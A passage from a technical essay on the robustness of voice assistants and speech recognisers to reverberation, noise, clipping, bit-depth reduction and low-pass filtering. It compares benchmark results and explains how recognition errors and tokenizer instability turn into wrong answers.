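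That points to the simulated reverberation. An RT60 of 3 seconds can describe both a voice next to the microphone and one across a hall, whereas recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 dB are fairly similar in any test. Liu and colleagues don't name their simulator, room sizes or speaker positions, so the direct-to-reverberant ratio could be much lower in VocalBench than in TELEVAL. TELEVAL's reverberation could also be milder than its stated RT60 suggests. By the formula above, the critical distance in its medium-sized room is about 0.8 metres at 3 seconds, and most speakers should be further away than that. Reflected sound should therefore dominate most of the recordings, which makes the small losses rather surprising. A shortened tail would help to explain them, but so would encoders trained on plenty of reverberant speech. Running both sets of requests through the same impulse responses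 would largely settle whether the simulated reverberation explains the difference between the benchmarks.

In VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues varied a "room size" parameter in a Microsoft toolkit instead of setting an RT60, so this third result is hard to place on the same scale as the other two. VITA, an open end-to-end model, failed even in mild reverberation, and its replies often became nearly unintelligible. The models built on Whisper's encoder held up better, and about equally well. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is VITA's own encoder, which had less training data than Whisper's.

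Their comparison of real and synthetic speech fits this explanation. VITA scored 2.15 out of 5 on CommonEval's volunteer recordings and 3.21 on synthetic versions of the same requests. None of the other five systems lost more than 0.21. But the two kinds of recording differ in more than reverberation. Encoder training may well explain why VITA does worse than other models on the same test, but it can't explain why GLM-4-Voice does much worse on one test than on another.

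### Noise and reverberation together

Reverberation does much more harm when there is also noise. The table compares TELEVAL scores in everyday noise with and without reverberation.

| Model and condition | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, noise | 66.0 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni, noise and reverberation | 64.3 | 62.0 | 61.3 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 38.0 |
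| Average of 11, noise | 57.8 | 57.3 | 55.8 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 40.1 |
| Average of 11, noise and reverberation | 51.3 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 25.1 |

At 0 dB, Qwen3-Omni answers 61.7% of the questions correctly with noise alone and 50.7% when reverberation is added. This 11-point drop is three times the drop from 3 seconds of reverberation without noise.

Some of this may come from a difference between the recordings. The average model loses 0.7 points with noise alone at 20 dB and 2.2 with the longest reverberation time alone, but 7.1 with noise and reverberation together. Such faint noise seems unlikely to make the same echoes three times as harmful, so the combined set probably contains harsher reverberation than the reverberation-only set. Li and colleagues don't give the combined set's RT60, so it is risky to subtract the separate losses from the combined loss and treat the remainder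 as the effect of combining noise and reverberation.

The trend across the table is better evidence that noise and reverberation compound, if the reverberation is similar at every noise level. Adding reverberation worsens the average model's score by 6.5 points at 20 dB and by 15.1 points at −5 dB. For Qwen3-Omni, the effect grows from 1.7 points to 18 over the same range.

This may be because reverberation pushes a recording further down the steep part of the noise curve. Suppose half of the speech energy reaches the microphone in the late tail, where it interferes with later sounds. At a nominal 0 dB, the ratio of the useful half of the speech to the noise plus the other half is then −4.8 dB. This rough calculation exaggerates the harm, because the tail is a smeared copy of the speech, and models evidently handle it well when there is no noise.

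In the table, the average model scores 42.1% with reverberation when the customer's voice is 5 dB louder than the noise. By interpolation, it would get the same score on these recordings without reverberation if the voice were about 4 dB quieter than the noise.

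## Clipping and low-pass filtering

A room and a low-pass filter both change speech by convolution, which is *linear*. If the voice doubles in strength, so does the output, and if two sounds arrive together, the output is the sum of their separate outputs. They can weaken, strengthen or delay frequencies already in the sound, but they can't create new ones.

Clipping is *non-linear*, so when someone shouts into a phone held too close, the recording contains frequencies that weren't in their voice. Clipping is also harder to undo than low-pass filtering. With filtering, software can boost the weakened frequencies again if the filter's response is known and no noise was added afterwards. Clipping gives every sample beyond the limit the same value, so software can only estimate the original peaks.

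### Flat tops and new frequencies

If $T$ is the largest value the device can record, clipping turns each sample $x$ into

$$y = \max(-T, \min(T, x))$$

Samples between $-T$ and $T$ pass through unchanged.

The effect is easiest to see on a pure tone. Suppose a 200 Hz sine wave has an amplitude of 1 and the limit is 0.5. The clipped wave still repeats 200 times a second, but it has flat tops, and a sine wave has none. To build the flat tops, one has to add waves at odd multiples of the original frequency, or *odd harmonics*. In this case the result contains a 200 Hz wave with an amplitude of 0.61, a 600 Hz wave with 0.14, a 1,000 Hz wave with 0.03, and still weaker ones above. Even multiples don't appear, because the second half of each cycle is the first half turned upside down, and even harmonics lack that symmetry. (A microphone that clips only the upper peaks does produce them.)

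As the limit falls towards zero, the sine wave approaches a square wave, which is proportional to

$$\sin\theta + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\theta + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5\theta + \dots$$

The third harmonic is then only 9.5 dB weaker than the original tone.

A steady vowel has energy at every multiple of its pitch. Clipping doesn't change how often the wave repeats, so the energy it adds falls on those same multiples, mostly filling in the valleys between the spectral peaks that distinguish one vowel from another. Clipping does more damage to a mixture of sounds, such as a shout over a car horn, because it also adds energy at frequencies that aren't multiples of either sound's pitch. For example, a 500 Hz tone and a 700 Hz tone clipped together also produce energy at 300 Hz and 900 Hz.

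The usual causes of clipping are a loud voice, a mouth too close to the microphone, a gust of wind, or an amplifier set too high. Liu and colleagues mention poor microphones and excessive volume as causes.

### Why clipped speech stays intelligible

Moderate clipping mainly damages the parts of speech that can lose some detail and still be recognized. In "fifteen", the vowels are loud, long and redundant, while the two *f*s are faint, short and easily lost. If an *f* peaks at a tenth of the vowel's peak amplitude and the clipping threshold is a fifth of it, clipping flattens the vowel severely and leaves the *f* untouched.

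In a 1948 experiment, the psychologists J. C. R. Licklider and Irwin Pollack clipped speech so severely that only two levels remained, showing whether the original wave was above or below zero. Listeners still understood many of the words, and they understood more when the experimenters boosted the high frequencies before clipping.

Such a signal retains only the timing of its zero crossings. A wave dominated by 500 Hz crosses zero about 1,000 times a second, and the hiss of an *s* does so many thousands of times, so the crossings still show which frequencies dominate at each moment. Boosting the high frequencies before clipping gives the weaker upper peaks of a vowel more influence over where the crossings fall.

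The two-level signal loses all differences in loudness, so a faint hum between words comes out as loud as the words. This matters more for speech recorded on a phone in a kitchen than for clean synthetic speech.

### Which way TELEVAL's scale runs

To set the limit for each recording, Li and colleagues take twice the mean absolute value of its samples and multiply by a factor $k$ between 0.1 and 0.6:

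$$T = 2k \cdot \overline{|x|}$$

Read literally, this makes 0.1 the harshest setting because it gives the lowest limit. If the samples follow a Laplace distribution, a rough model of speech in which small values are more common than large ones, the share of samples beyond the limit is $e^{-2k}$, or 82% at $k = 0.1$ and 30% at $k = 0.6$.

The scores go in the opposite direction. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of five models answered correctly, and the average for all 11 models in the full results.

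| Model | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio-Instruct | 79.3 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 71.0 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.7 |
| Freeze-Omni | 57.7 | 52.3 | 52.0 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 53.0 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 36.3 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
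| Average of 11 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 53.3 |

All 11 models score lower at 0.6 than at 0.1, by almost 3 points on average, which suggests that 0.6 is the harsher setting. An early version of the TELEVAL paper also lists 0.6 among the "worst acoustic conditions", and Mimo-Audio-Instruct's published worst-case average of 56.97% can be reproduced only with its score at 0.6. Its score at 0.1 would give 57.24%.

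So 0.6 is almost certainly the harshest setting, and the written description doesn't match the recordings. The software may multiply by $1-k$ instead of $k$. The harshest limit would then be 0.8 times the mean absolute value, not 0.2 times, and by the same rough model it would clip 45% of the samples rather than 82%. Anyone reproducing the test should check the code first.

Either way, the losses are small. At 0.6 the average model loses 5.1 points, or 3.9 without SpeechGPT-2.0-preview, which loses 17.3. That is less than the loss from babble at 5 dB. The exception among the stronger models is a late 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio, which scores 52.3% at this setting. Li and colleagues give its clean score as about 61% in the early version of their paper and 68.3% in the current one, so clipping lowers its score by either about 9 points or about 16.

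### Larger losses in VocalBench

Clipping does much more harm in VocalBench. Liu and colleagues publish exact scores for only one clipping strength, at which GLM-4-Voice keeps 59.6% of its clean score and Freeze-Omni keeps 52.7%. Subtracting the minimum of the five-point scale from each score lowers these figures to 44% and 28%.

This setting is labeled "1e-4", or 0.0001, but the paper doesn't state what the number is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of the largest value a recording can hold, the clipping is close to the extreme case that Licklider and Pollack studied. In a 16-bit file, the limit would be 3.3 on a scale that runs to 32,767, so samples could take only the seven whole values from −3 to 3. If the mean absolute value of the speech were 3% of full scale, this limit would be one-sixtieth of the limit given by the harshest literal reading of TELEVAL's formula.

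Such a recording would also be extremely quiet unless the testers amplified it again. *SURE-Voice* (2026) describes a front end that decides whether a recording contains enough evidence of speech for a model to answer. One of its rules rejects any recording whose peak is below 0.0001, which would exclude a 16-bit recording that peaks at 3 out of 32,767.

GLM-4-Voice and Freeze-Omni may be failing partly because the clipped speech is faint, and not only because its peaks are flat. When Chen and colleagues varied the volume of clean requests, most assistants gave stable answers over a wide range and got notably worse only when the speech was extremely quiet. Amplifying the clipped files to a normal level and rerunning the test would separate the effect of low volume from that of clipping.

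Whatever the number means, the clipped recordings must still contain most of what the customer said, since Kimi-Audio scores 3.11 on them and 3.09 on clean speech, and VocalNet-8B also loses nothing. The losses of GLM-4-Voice and Freeze-Omni are therefore failures of robustness, which isn't certain for losses with babble at −5 dB.

### Fewer bits per sample

VoiceBench, by Chen and colleagues, also tests clipping, lowering the limit step by step in decibels. Its "compression" test reduces the *bit depth*, the number of bits that store each sample. The name is misleading because "compression" usually refers either to codecs such as MP3, which make files smaller, or to a process that evens out loud and quiet passages.

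With $b$ bits, a sample can take $2^b$ values. Sixteen bits allow 65,536, eight allow 256, and four allow only 16. The software rounds each sample to the nearest permitted value, and the rounding error behaves much like added noise. For a sine wave that uses the full range, the signal-to-noise ratio is about

$$6.02\,b + 1.76 \text{ dB}$$

This gives 98 dB for 16 bits, 50 dB for 8 bits and 26 dB for 4 bits. Speech rarely uses the full range, so its ratio is lower.

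Rounding is non-linear, like clipping, but coarse rounding removes the quietest samples, whereas clipping flattens the loudest. With four bits, the steps are an eighth of full scale apart, and any sample smaller than a sixteenth of full scale becomes zero. The vowels of "fifteen" would have a coarsely stepped waveform, and both *f*s could become silent.

Chen and colleagues present the test as a simulation of lossy transmission or limited hardware. It models a very cheap converter reasonably well but a phone call poorly. Traditional digital telephony gets by with eight bits per sample because it spaces its levels logarithmically, with finer steps for quiet sounds. Modern codecs analyse short stretches of sound instead of rounding each sample separately, and they allocate their bits to the parts that listeners are most likely to notice.

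As with reverberation, the assistants built on Whisper's encoder were about equally robust in these tests, and the cascade of Whisper and LLaMA did slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that transcription acts as a kind of noise removal, because the language model receives only words.

### The slope of a filter

Blocked microphone ports, ageing hardware, badly aimed beamforming and telephone lines can all act as low-pass filters.

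The *cutoff* of a filter suggests a cliff, but many filters are closer to a hillside. TELEVAL uses a second-order Butterworth filter, a standard design with a smooth response. The share of power that it passes at frequency $f$ is

$$|H(f)|^2 = \frac{1}{1 + (f/f_c)^4}$$

where $f_c$ is the cutoff. At the cutoff itself, half the power gets through, a loss of 3 dB. Well above it, the loss grows by 12 dB each time the frequency doubles. The table gives the loss in decibels for three of the eight cutoffs.

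| Cutoff | 500 Hz | 1,000 Hz | 3,000 Hz | 5,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 1 | 5 | 23 | 32 |
| 400 Hz | 5 | 16 | 35 | 44 |
| 100 Hz | 28 | 40 | 59 | 68 |

The low-pass filter's 100 Hz cutoff is below the pitch of most voices, yet the filter weakens higher frequencies but does not remove them. It reduces sound at 1,000 Hz to a ten-thousandth of its power and sound at 3,000 Hz to about a millionth.

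The scores barely react until the last step.

| Model | Clean | 800 Hz | 400 Hz | 200 Hz | 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio-Instruct | 79.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 71.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 66.3 |
| Freeze-Omni | 57.7 | 56.7 | 57.7 | 55.0 | 46.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 53.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 47.0 |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 36.3 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 22.3 | 15.7 |
| Average of 11 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.1 |

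### Why a 100 Hz cutoff does so little

With a low-pass cutoff of 100 Hz, Qwen3-Omni answers 66.3% of the questions, 14 fewer out of 300 than on clean speech. The filter must therefore have left some sound above a few hundred hertz, because without it the recording would contain the voice's intonation and almost nothing to distinguish syllables.

The likely explanation is the logarithm in the log-mel spectrogram. A filter multiplies the energy in each frequency band by a fixed number, and on a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes subtraction:

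$$\log\left(|H|^2 E\right) = \log E + \log |H|^2$$

The filter lowers every cell in the 1,000 Hz band by 40 dB and every cell in the 3,000 Hz band by 59 dB, but the rises and falls over time within each band stay the same size. The pattern of the speech is therefore still present, and an encoder that has learned to handle different microphones may be able to ignore the difference in level between bands.

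This works only while the weakened bands stay above the lowest level that the file and the encoder can represent. Whisper's published code sets such a floor 80 dB below the loudest cell in the spectrogram and raises any weaker cell to it. Suppose the loudest cell is at 200 Hz and the second peak of a vowel, at 2,000 Hz, is 25 dB weaker. The 100 Hz filter attenuates the 200 Hz cell by 12 dB and the vowel peak by 52 dB, which leaves them 65 dB apart, so the peak stays within Whisper's range. An *s* at 5,000 Hz that starts 40 dB below the loudest cell ends up 96 dB below it and disappears.

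Rounding to 16 bits sets a similar limit. Suppose the speech has an average power 26 dB below the maximum. In each 500 Hz band of the spectrum, the rounding noise is about 113 dB below the maximum. If the band around 2,000 Hz holds a hundredth of the speech power, the speech there is 15 dB above the rounding noise after filtering. Around 4,000 Hz, the speech is weaker and the filter attenuates it by 64 dB, so it would probably fall below the noise unless the software amplified the recording before saving it.

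By both estimates, the vowels survive but the hiss of *s* and *f* is lost. Speech over a poor telephone line is roughly similar, and people can still follow it. This pattern would also fit the modest drop in scores between 200 and 100 Hz.

All this is an inference from the filter's formula. Li and colleagues didn't test it, and Qwen3-Omni, which has its own encoder, may use a different floor from Whisper's. But it fits other results. The assistants in VoiceBench tolerated large changes in volume, and turning down the volume is the simplest way to lower a band without adding noise. The comparison with white noise is stronger evidence, and it suggests that weakening a sound matters much less than covering it. At 0 dB, white noise leaves the high frequencies at full strength but masks them, and Qwen3-Omni scores 58.7%. The model scores nearly 8 points higher with the 100 Hz filter, which makes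 those frequencies hundreds of thousands of times weaker but hides only the faintest of them.

A model could in principle also detect the filter itself, because the tilt is visible in the spectrogram. *MRMAD* (2026), a benchmark of how well audio models perceive degraded sound, includes a task in which the model receives two low-pass-filtered clips and has to identify the more strongly filtered one. An assistant that could do this reliably might tell the courier's customer that something is covering the microphone.

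### The same cutoff in English and Mandarin

VocalBench's "far-field" setting applies a 400 Hz low-pass filter, which reduces GLM-4-Voice's score to 40.7% of its clean value. On TELEVAL, with the same nominal cutoff, the model scores 51.3%, compared with 53.0% on clean audio.

*VocalBench-zh* uses the same two nominal settings as VocalBench but with requests in Mandarin, which makes the comparison more informative. The table gives the percentage of its clean score that each of six models kept. For the two VocalBench tests, the percentages are calculated after subtracting the minimum of the five-point scale from both scores.

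| Model | 400 Hz, TELEVAL | 400 Hz, VocalBench-zh | 400 Hz, VocalBench | Clipping, TELEVAL (0.6) | Clipping, VocalBench-zh | Clipping, VocalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 97 | 79 | 18 | 93 | 79 | 44 |
| Freeze-Omni | 100 | 77 | 32 | 86 | 39 | 28 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 93 | 107 | 79 | 98 | 95 | 47 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 99 | 84 | 70 | 93 | 68 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 101 | 92 | 93 | 95 | 89 | 88 |
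| Kimi-Audio | 101 | 93 | 81 | 95 | 93 | 101 |

VocalBench may have used a steeper filter, but it can't have removed nearly all sound above 400 Hz. Liu and colleagues give the cutoff but not the filter's order, which greatly affects how much sound remains. With a 400 Hz cutoff, a second-order Butterworth filter weakens 1,000 Hz by 16 dB, while an eighth-order one weakens it by 64 dB. The eighth-order filter also weakens 3,000 Hz by 140 dB, which exceeds the dynamic range of a 16-bit file. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni keeps 93% of its score on the same English recordings, so the filter must have left enough sound for at least one model to follow most requests.

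Language seems to explain more of the difference. GLM-4-Voice keeps 79% of its performance in Mandarin and 18% in English, and Freeze-Omni keeps 77% and 32%. Low-pass filtering may harm Mandarin less because Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, and the filter preserves pitch better than anything else in the voice. But Qwen2.5-Omni does equally well in both languages, so a model can still understand the filtered English. Training on imperfect English speech probably matters more. The comparison also assumes that both VocalBench tests used the same filter, which the matching labels suggest but don't prove.

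GLM-4-Voice turns speech into discrete tokens and Freeze-Omni uses continuous vectors, but both do badly on the English tests, so the form of the input doesn't explain the pattern.

The Mandarin test also includes a cascade of Whisper and Qwen3-8B, whose rank depends on whether relative or absolute scores are compared. With low-pass filtering at 400 Hz, it keeps 81.9% of its clean score by the published measure, the smallest share of all 15 systems, but its score of 3.88 out of 5 is still the fourth highest. Its score with clipping, 3.77, is also the fourth highest. Qwen3-Omni loses almost nothing in either condition, though its scores of 4.97 and 4.93 are again close to the maximum. Chen and colleagues used the same version of Whisper in their cascade and found it slightly more robust than the end-to-end models, so the recogniser alone can't explain the large relative drop here.

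### Noise after the filter

If the models cope with low-pass filtering because the high frequencies remain faint but clean, a realistic test should add noise, and its effect will depend on whether it is added before or after the filter. Traffic noise that enters through a blocked microphone port is filtered along with the voice, so the signal-to-noise ratio in each band stays the same. Noise from the microphone's own electronics comes after the blockage and keeps its full strength, so the ratio falls in the bands where the filter weakens the voice.

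Suppose the voice is normally 40 dB above that electronic noise in every band. With a 100 Hz filter in front, the voice is level with the noise at 1,000 Hz and 19 dB below it at 3,000 Hz. With a 400 Hz filter, the voice is 24 dB above the noise at 1,000 Hz and 5 dB above it at 3,000 Hz. So TELEVAL's milder cutoffs might remain fairly harmless in practice, while the 100 Hz cutoff would probably cause a severe loss instead of a small one. A codec could have a similar effect, because there is little reason for it to encode frequencies that are too faint for a person to hear.

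A test for telephone calls needs a steeper cutoff. A traditional line passes roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz and cuts off sharply on both sides. In a spectrogram with 128 mel bands up to 8,000 Hz, that leaves about 72 bands with speech in them and 56 nearly empty. TELEVAL's 800 Hz filter has a much lower cutoff, but it leaves some sound at 5,000 Hz, where a telephone line passes almost none. Good recognisers cope with telephone audio, getting about 6% of the words wrong in recorded conversations by Jurafsky and Martin's figures. But an assistant that has to tell "fifteen" from "fifty" in a short request gets less help from context than a recogniser that transcribes a whole conversation.

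Filtering and clipping can also occur together. When a blocked microphone port muffles the customer's voice, the phone's automatic gain control raises the volume to compensate. If it raises the volume too far, the strong low frequencies clip. The weakened high frequencies are only small ripples on the large, slow wave of the low frequencies, so clipping removes them wherever it flattens that wave.

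## How recognition errors become wrong answers

A transcript with several errors can still lead to the right answer if the rest of the request shows that those words are wrong and only one correction makes sense. Otherwise, even one error can result in a mistake such as a parcel being sent to the wrong house.

### What context can repair

Each transcript below has one error in seven words, so all four have a word error rate (WER) of 14%.

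| Customer says | Recogniser writes | Type of error | Can context repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| send a package to fifteen Oak Street | send a cabbage to fifteen Oak Street | ordinary word | Almost always |
| send a package to fifteen Oak Street | send a package to fifteen Hope Street | name | Only if the town has no Hope Street |
| send a package to fifteen Oak Street | send a package to fifty Oak Street | number | Only if Oak Street has no number 50 |
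| do not send it to Oak Street | do send it to Oak Street | negation | Hardly ever |

To repair an error, a language model has to combine two kinds of knowledge: how easily the recogniser confuses two words, and how likely each word is in that position. Let $x$ be the word in the transcript, $c$ the rest of the request, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ two words the customer might have said. If the recogniser's confusions don't depend on the context, the odds are

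$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid x, c)}{P(w_2 \mid x, c)} = \frac{P(x \mid w_1)}{P(x \mid w_2)} \times \frac{P(w_1 \mid c)}{P(w_2 \mid c)}$$

Suppose a courier company's speech recogniser transcribes "package" as "cabbage" once in 1,000 times, and nearly always transcribes "cabbage" correctly. If customers say "send a package" 10,000 times as often as "send a cabbage", then when a transcript reads "send a cabbage", the odds are about 10 to 1 that the customer said "package".

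The context of a house number usually gives little reason to prefer "fifteen" or "fifty". Suppose that beside a busy road the recogniser writes "fifty" for 10% of spoken "fifteens" and 90% of spoken "fifties", and that both numbers are equally common. When it writes "fifty", the odds are 9 to 1 that the speaker said "fifty". Accepting the word is therefore the right inference for a language model, but one in ten of these parcels will still go to the wrong house. Only outside information, such as a saved address or a map, would help.

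In VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues report results that fit this distinction. They had GPT-4o add grammatical errors or mispronunciations to the requests, which a synthesiser then read aloud without acoustic distortion. Their cascade of Whisper and LLaMA scored 4.68 out of 5 on the original requests, 4.62 with grammatical errors and 4.00 with mispronunciations such as "phenomemon". Their explanation is that a mispronunciation often puts a different word in the transcript, whereas a grammatical slip usually preserves the meaning and is common in the text that language models learn from.

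Whether a recognition error leads to a wrong answer depends as much on the task as on the error. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Jayadev Billa extracted the words that seem to form inside Ultravox, an end-to-end model, as it processes speech. Only about a third of these words appeared in the correct transcript. Billa then gave the garbled text to a separate copy of the same language model.

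| Task | Ultravox, from the audio (%) | Language model, from the garbled text (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 86.7 | 88.1 | 25 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 84.2 | 51.3 | 50 |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9 | 33.1 | 20 |

The garbled text worked as well as the audio for identifying topics, because a word like "football" or "stocks" is enough. It was almost useless for identifying sentiment, because losing a "not" or "hardly" can reverse the meaning.

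### The same error rate, different answers

Chen and colleagues applied many kinds of variation to their 199 requests and measured the cascade's WER and answer quality. Quality generally fell as WER rose. But at error rates near 50%, quality scores differed by about 1.5 points, more than a third of the range from the lowest mark to the highest.

The average request in this set has 16 words, so a rate of 50% means eight errors. A recogniser could reach that figure in very different ways:

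- It gets eight small words wrong, such as "a" and "the", and the request is still clear.
- It gets the eight most informative words wrong, and the request is lost.
- It transcribes all 16 words correctly and then adds eight that nobody said.

Two conditions with the same average WER can also produce different scores because the errors are spread differently across requests. If half the requests in a condition have perfect transcripts and the other half have every word wrong, the WER is again 50%. The cascade would then score about 4.7 on the first half and close to 1 on the second, for an average near 2.8. If every request instead had a few harmless errors and a few extra words, the average score could be much higher.

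The language model also affects how much recognition errors lower the score. Both of Chen and colleagues' cascades use the same version of Whisper, so LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-4o should have received essentially the same transcripts. Across all of VoiceBench, LLaMA scored 81.84 out of 100 on typed requests and 76.77 on spoken ones, a loss of 5.07 points (the paper's table gives this figure, but its text gives 4.37). GPT-4o lost 2.52 points. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, LLaMA lost 9 points and GPT-4o just over 1.

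Word error rates are also a poor guide to which system will answer better. On clean audiobooks, Qwen2-Audio gets 1.6% of the words wrong and Whisper 1.8%. Yet Qwen2-Audio scores 55.26 on VoiceBench's spoken requests, more than 20 points below a cascade in which LLaMA answers from Whisper's transcripts.

### Words that nobody said

If a recogniser omits a house number and outputs "send a package to Oak Street", the language model can detect that the number is missing. If the recogniser invents a number, as in "send a package to twelve Oak Street", the sentence looks complete. Researchers call such invented words *hallucinations*.

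Recognition errors can arise because many recognisers work partly like language models. Whisper, for example, predicts each piece of text from the sound and the text it has already written. When the sound carries little information, the preceding text has more influence, and the output can be fluent but unrelated to the recording. That fluency makes the error hard to detect for the language model that receives the transcript.

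*Back to Basics* (2026) introduced WildASR, a benchmark that tests recognisers in four languages on material drawn from real human speech, varying the acoustic conditions, the speakers and the way they talk. The overview *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in WildASR, transcripts of clipped and cut-off recordings contained words nobody said. An agent that relies on such a transcript can act on information the user never gave.

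*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) uses 10,058 WildASR recordings, which include clipping, phone codecs, gaps filled with noise, distant microphones, reverberation and accents. In one recording, the speaker said that a lot of things about birds "still look like a dinosaur". The recogniser wrote only "there are other things about her that look like a". That is a word error rate of 40% (six errors in 15 words), but the transcript is about a woman, and nothing in it shows that the speaker was talking about birds or dinosaurs.

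How often this happens depends on the recordings and the definition. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a search for two signs that can be detected without a human transcript: six or more repeats of the same token in a row, and words where a separate speech detector finds no speech. The search found 33 cases in 8,000 clips from podcasts and YouTube (0.41%), but only one in 8,000 clips of carefully selected read speech.

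These rates probably underestimate the rates for an assistant in daily use. Neither sign would detect the errors in the dinosaur transcript, because it has no long repeats and its invented words replace words that somebody said. The podcast clips also begin and end with speech, whereas a smart speaker that listens all day receives a lot of silence and household noise. However, a good speech detector can discard most of that silence before it reaches the recogniser.

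### Text inside an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model may build something like a transcript internally. At each layer, Billa converted the hidden states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary. Almost none of the words from the early layers appeared in the true transcript, but 34% did by the last layer of Ultravox. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the model's internal text included "the House of Commons in July".

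Ultravox's mistakes also resemble those of a cascade. Billa built a cascade from Whisper and Llama-3.1-8B, the language model that Ultravox is built on. When both systems got a commonsense question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 85% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. One question was about a "mountie" at a subway station. Both systems misrecognized the word as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

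Some errors that both systems make don't come from speech recognition. When both chose the wrong topic for a news story, the transcript was correct in 81% of cases, so the error came from the language model. When both got the sentiment wrong, the transcript contained errors in 66% of cases.

Billa also tried to show that the models need this internal text by removing the directions in the hidden states that best predict the words. This reduced Ultravox's accuracy on topics from 82.9% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 78.9%. But a model that could no longer recognize the words should still get about 25% by guessing. The zero score suggests that the procedure also destroyed the model's ability to produce a valid answer, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the shared wrong answers.

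### Shifted vectors and flipped tokens

Noise that shifts a continuous vector only slightly can change its discrete token if the vector lies near the boundary between two codebook entries. For example, if a codebook has only two entries, at 0 and 1, a clean sound with the value 0.49 becomes token 0. If noise moves the value to 0.51, the sound becomes token 1. The same shift would not change the token of a sound at 0.10.

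Real codebooks have many more boundaries. One type of tokenizer describes each moment of sound with 13 yes-or-no values, which gives 8,192 possible tokens. If noise has a 2% chance of flipping each value independently, all 13 values stay the same with probability $0.98^{13}$, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of the tokens change.

*StableToken* (Song, Zhang et al., 2025) measured this instability in existing tokenizers by comparing the token sequences for clean and distorted versions of the same speech. It counted substitutions, insertions and deletions, much as WER does for words. The figures below are averages over white, pink and brown noise, reduced bit depth and two sets of recorded noise.

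| Tokenizer | Codebooks | Tokens changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-500 | 1 | 20.2 |
| S³ Tokenizer (25 steps a second) | 1 | 26.2 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1 | 31.1 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 1 | 38.7 |
| Mimi, used in Moshi | 8 | 53.4 |

GLM-4-Voice turns the 2.4-second courier request into 30 tokens, of which about nine would change at its average rate. Moshi turns it into 240, of which about 128 would change. Extra codebooks tend to raise the rate because they encode fine detail, which noise disturbs most easily. In SpeechTokenizer, which Song and colleagues also tested, 27% of tokens changed with one codebook and 62% with eight.

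Part of the problem is that the same tokens have to represent the words, the voice and the recording conditions. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues, 2026) describes a tokenizer that removes most of the information about the speaker and the recording before forming tokens. It was significantly more stable under small amounts of noise than competing tokenizers.

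However, *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) points out that random noise can change a large share of tokens without changing the meaning. Several tokens may stand for slightly different versions of the same vowel, and a language model can learn to treat them alike, so Moshi's 128 changed tokens do not correspond to 128 misheard sounds.

To test whether tokenizer instability does harm, Song and colleagues attached different tokenizers to the same language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained each combination to transcribe speech. All performed about equally well on clean recordings. With recorded noise from an unfamiliar set at 0 dB, the combination using their own, more stable tokenizer got 20.3% of the words wrong, compared with 29.9% for a baseline.

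This is good evidence that the tokenizer affects robustness, but weaker evidence that stability is the reason. The new tokenizer was trained on noisy speech, so it may also have preserved more of the words. Song and colleagues' ablations do show that tests on clean speech can miss this instability. When they removed the part of the training that rewards agreement between clean and noisy input, the share of changed tokens in unfamiliar noise rose from 11.0% to 17.4%, while the error rate on clean audiobooks stayed at 2.03%.

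The experiment doesn't include continuous vectors, so it can't show whether they are more robust than tokens. In TELEVAL's loudest babble, GLM-4-Voice, which uses tokens, keeps 34% of its score on clean audio, while Freeze-Omni, which uses continuous vectors, keeps 16%. The two models also have different encoders and language models, so the comparison is at most a reason not to assume that tokens are always worse.

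### Does transcription protect the answer?

Chen and colleagues found their cascade slightly more robust than the end-to-end systems of 2024, and they credit transcription, which they say acts as a kind of noise removal. Li and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite in TELEVAL: noise strongly affects a cascade's recogniser but barely changes an end-to-end model's speech representation.

In theory, transcription can't add anything. The recogniser produces the transcript $T$ from the audio $A$ alone, so $T$ can't contain more information about the correct answer $Y$ than the audio does:

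$$I(T;Y) \le I(A;Y)$$

Noise should widen the gap. The audio may still show that the word was either "fifteen" or "fifty", while an ordinary transcript contains only one of them. An ideal end-to-end model would therefore do at least as well as any cascade. If real ones do worse, it is probably because they haven't learned to use the information in the audio, whereas text is the input that language models handle best.

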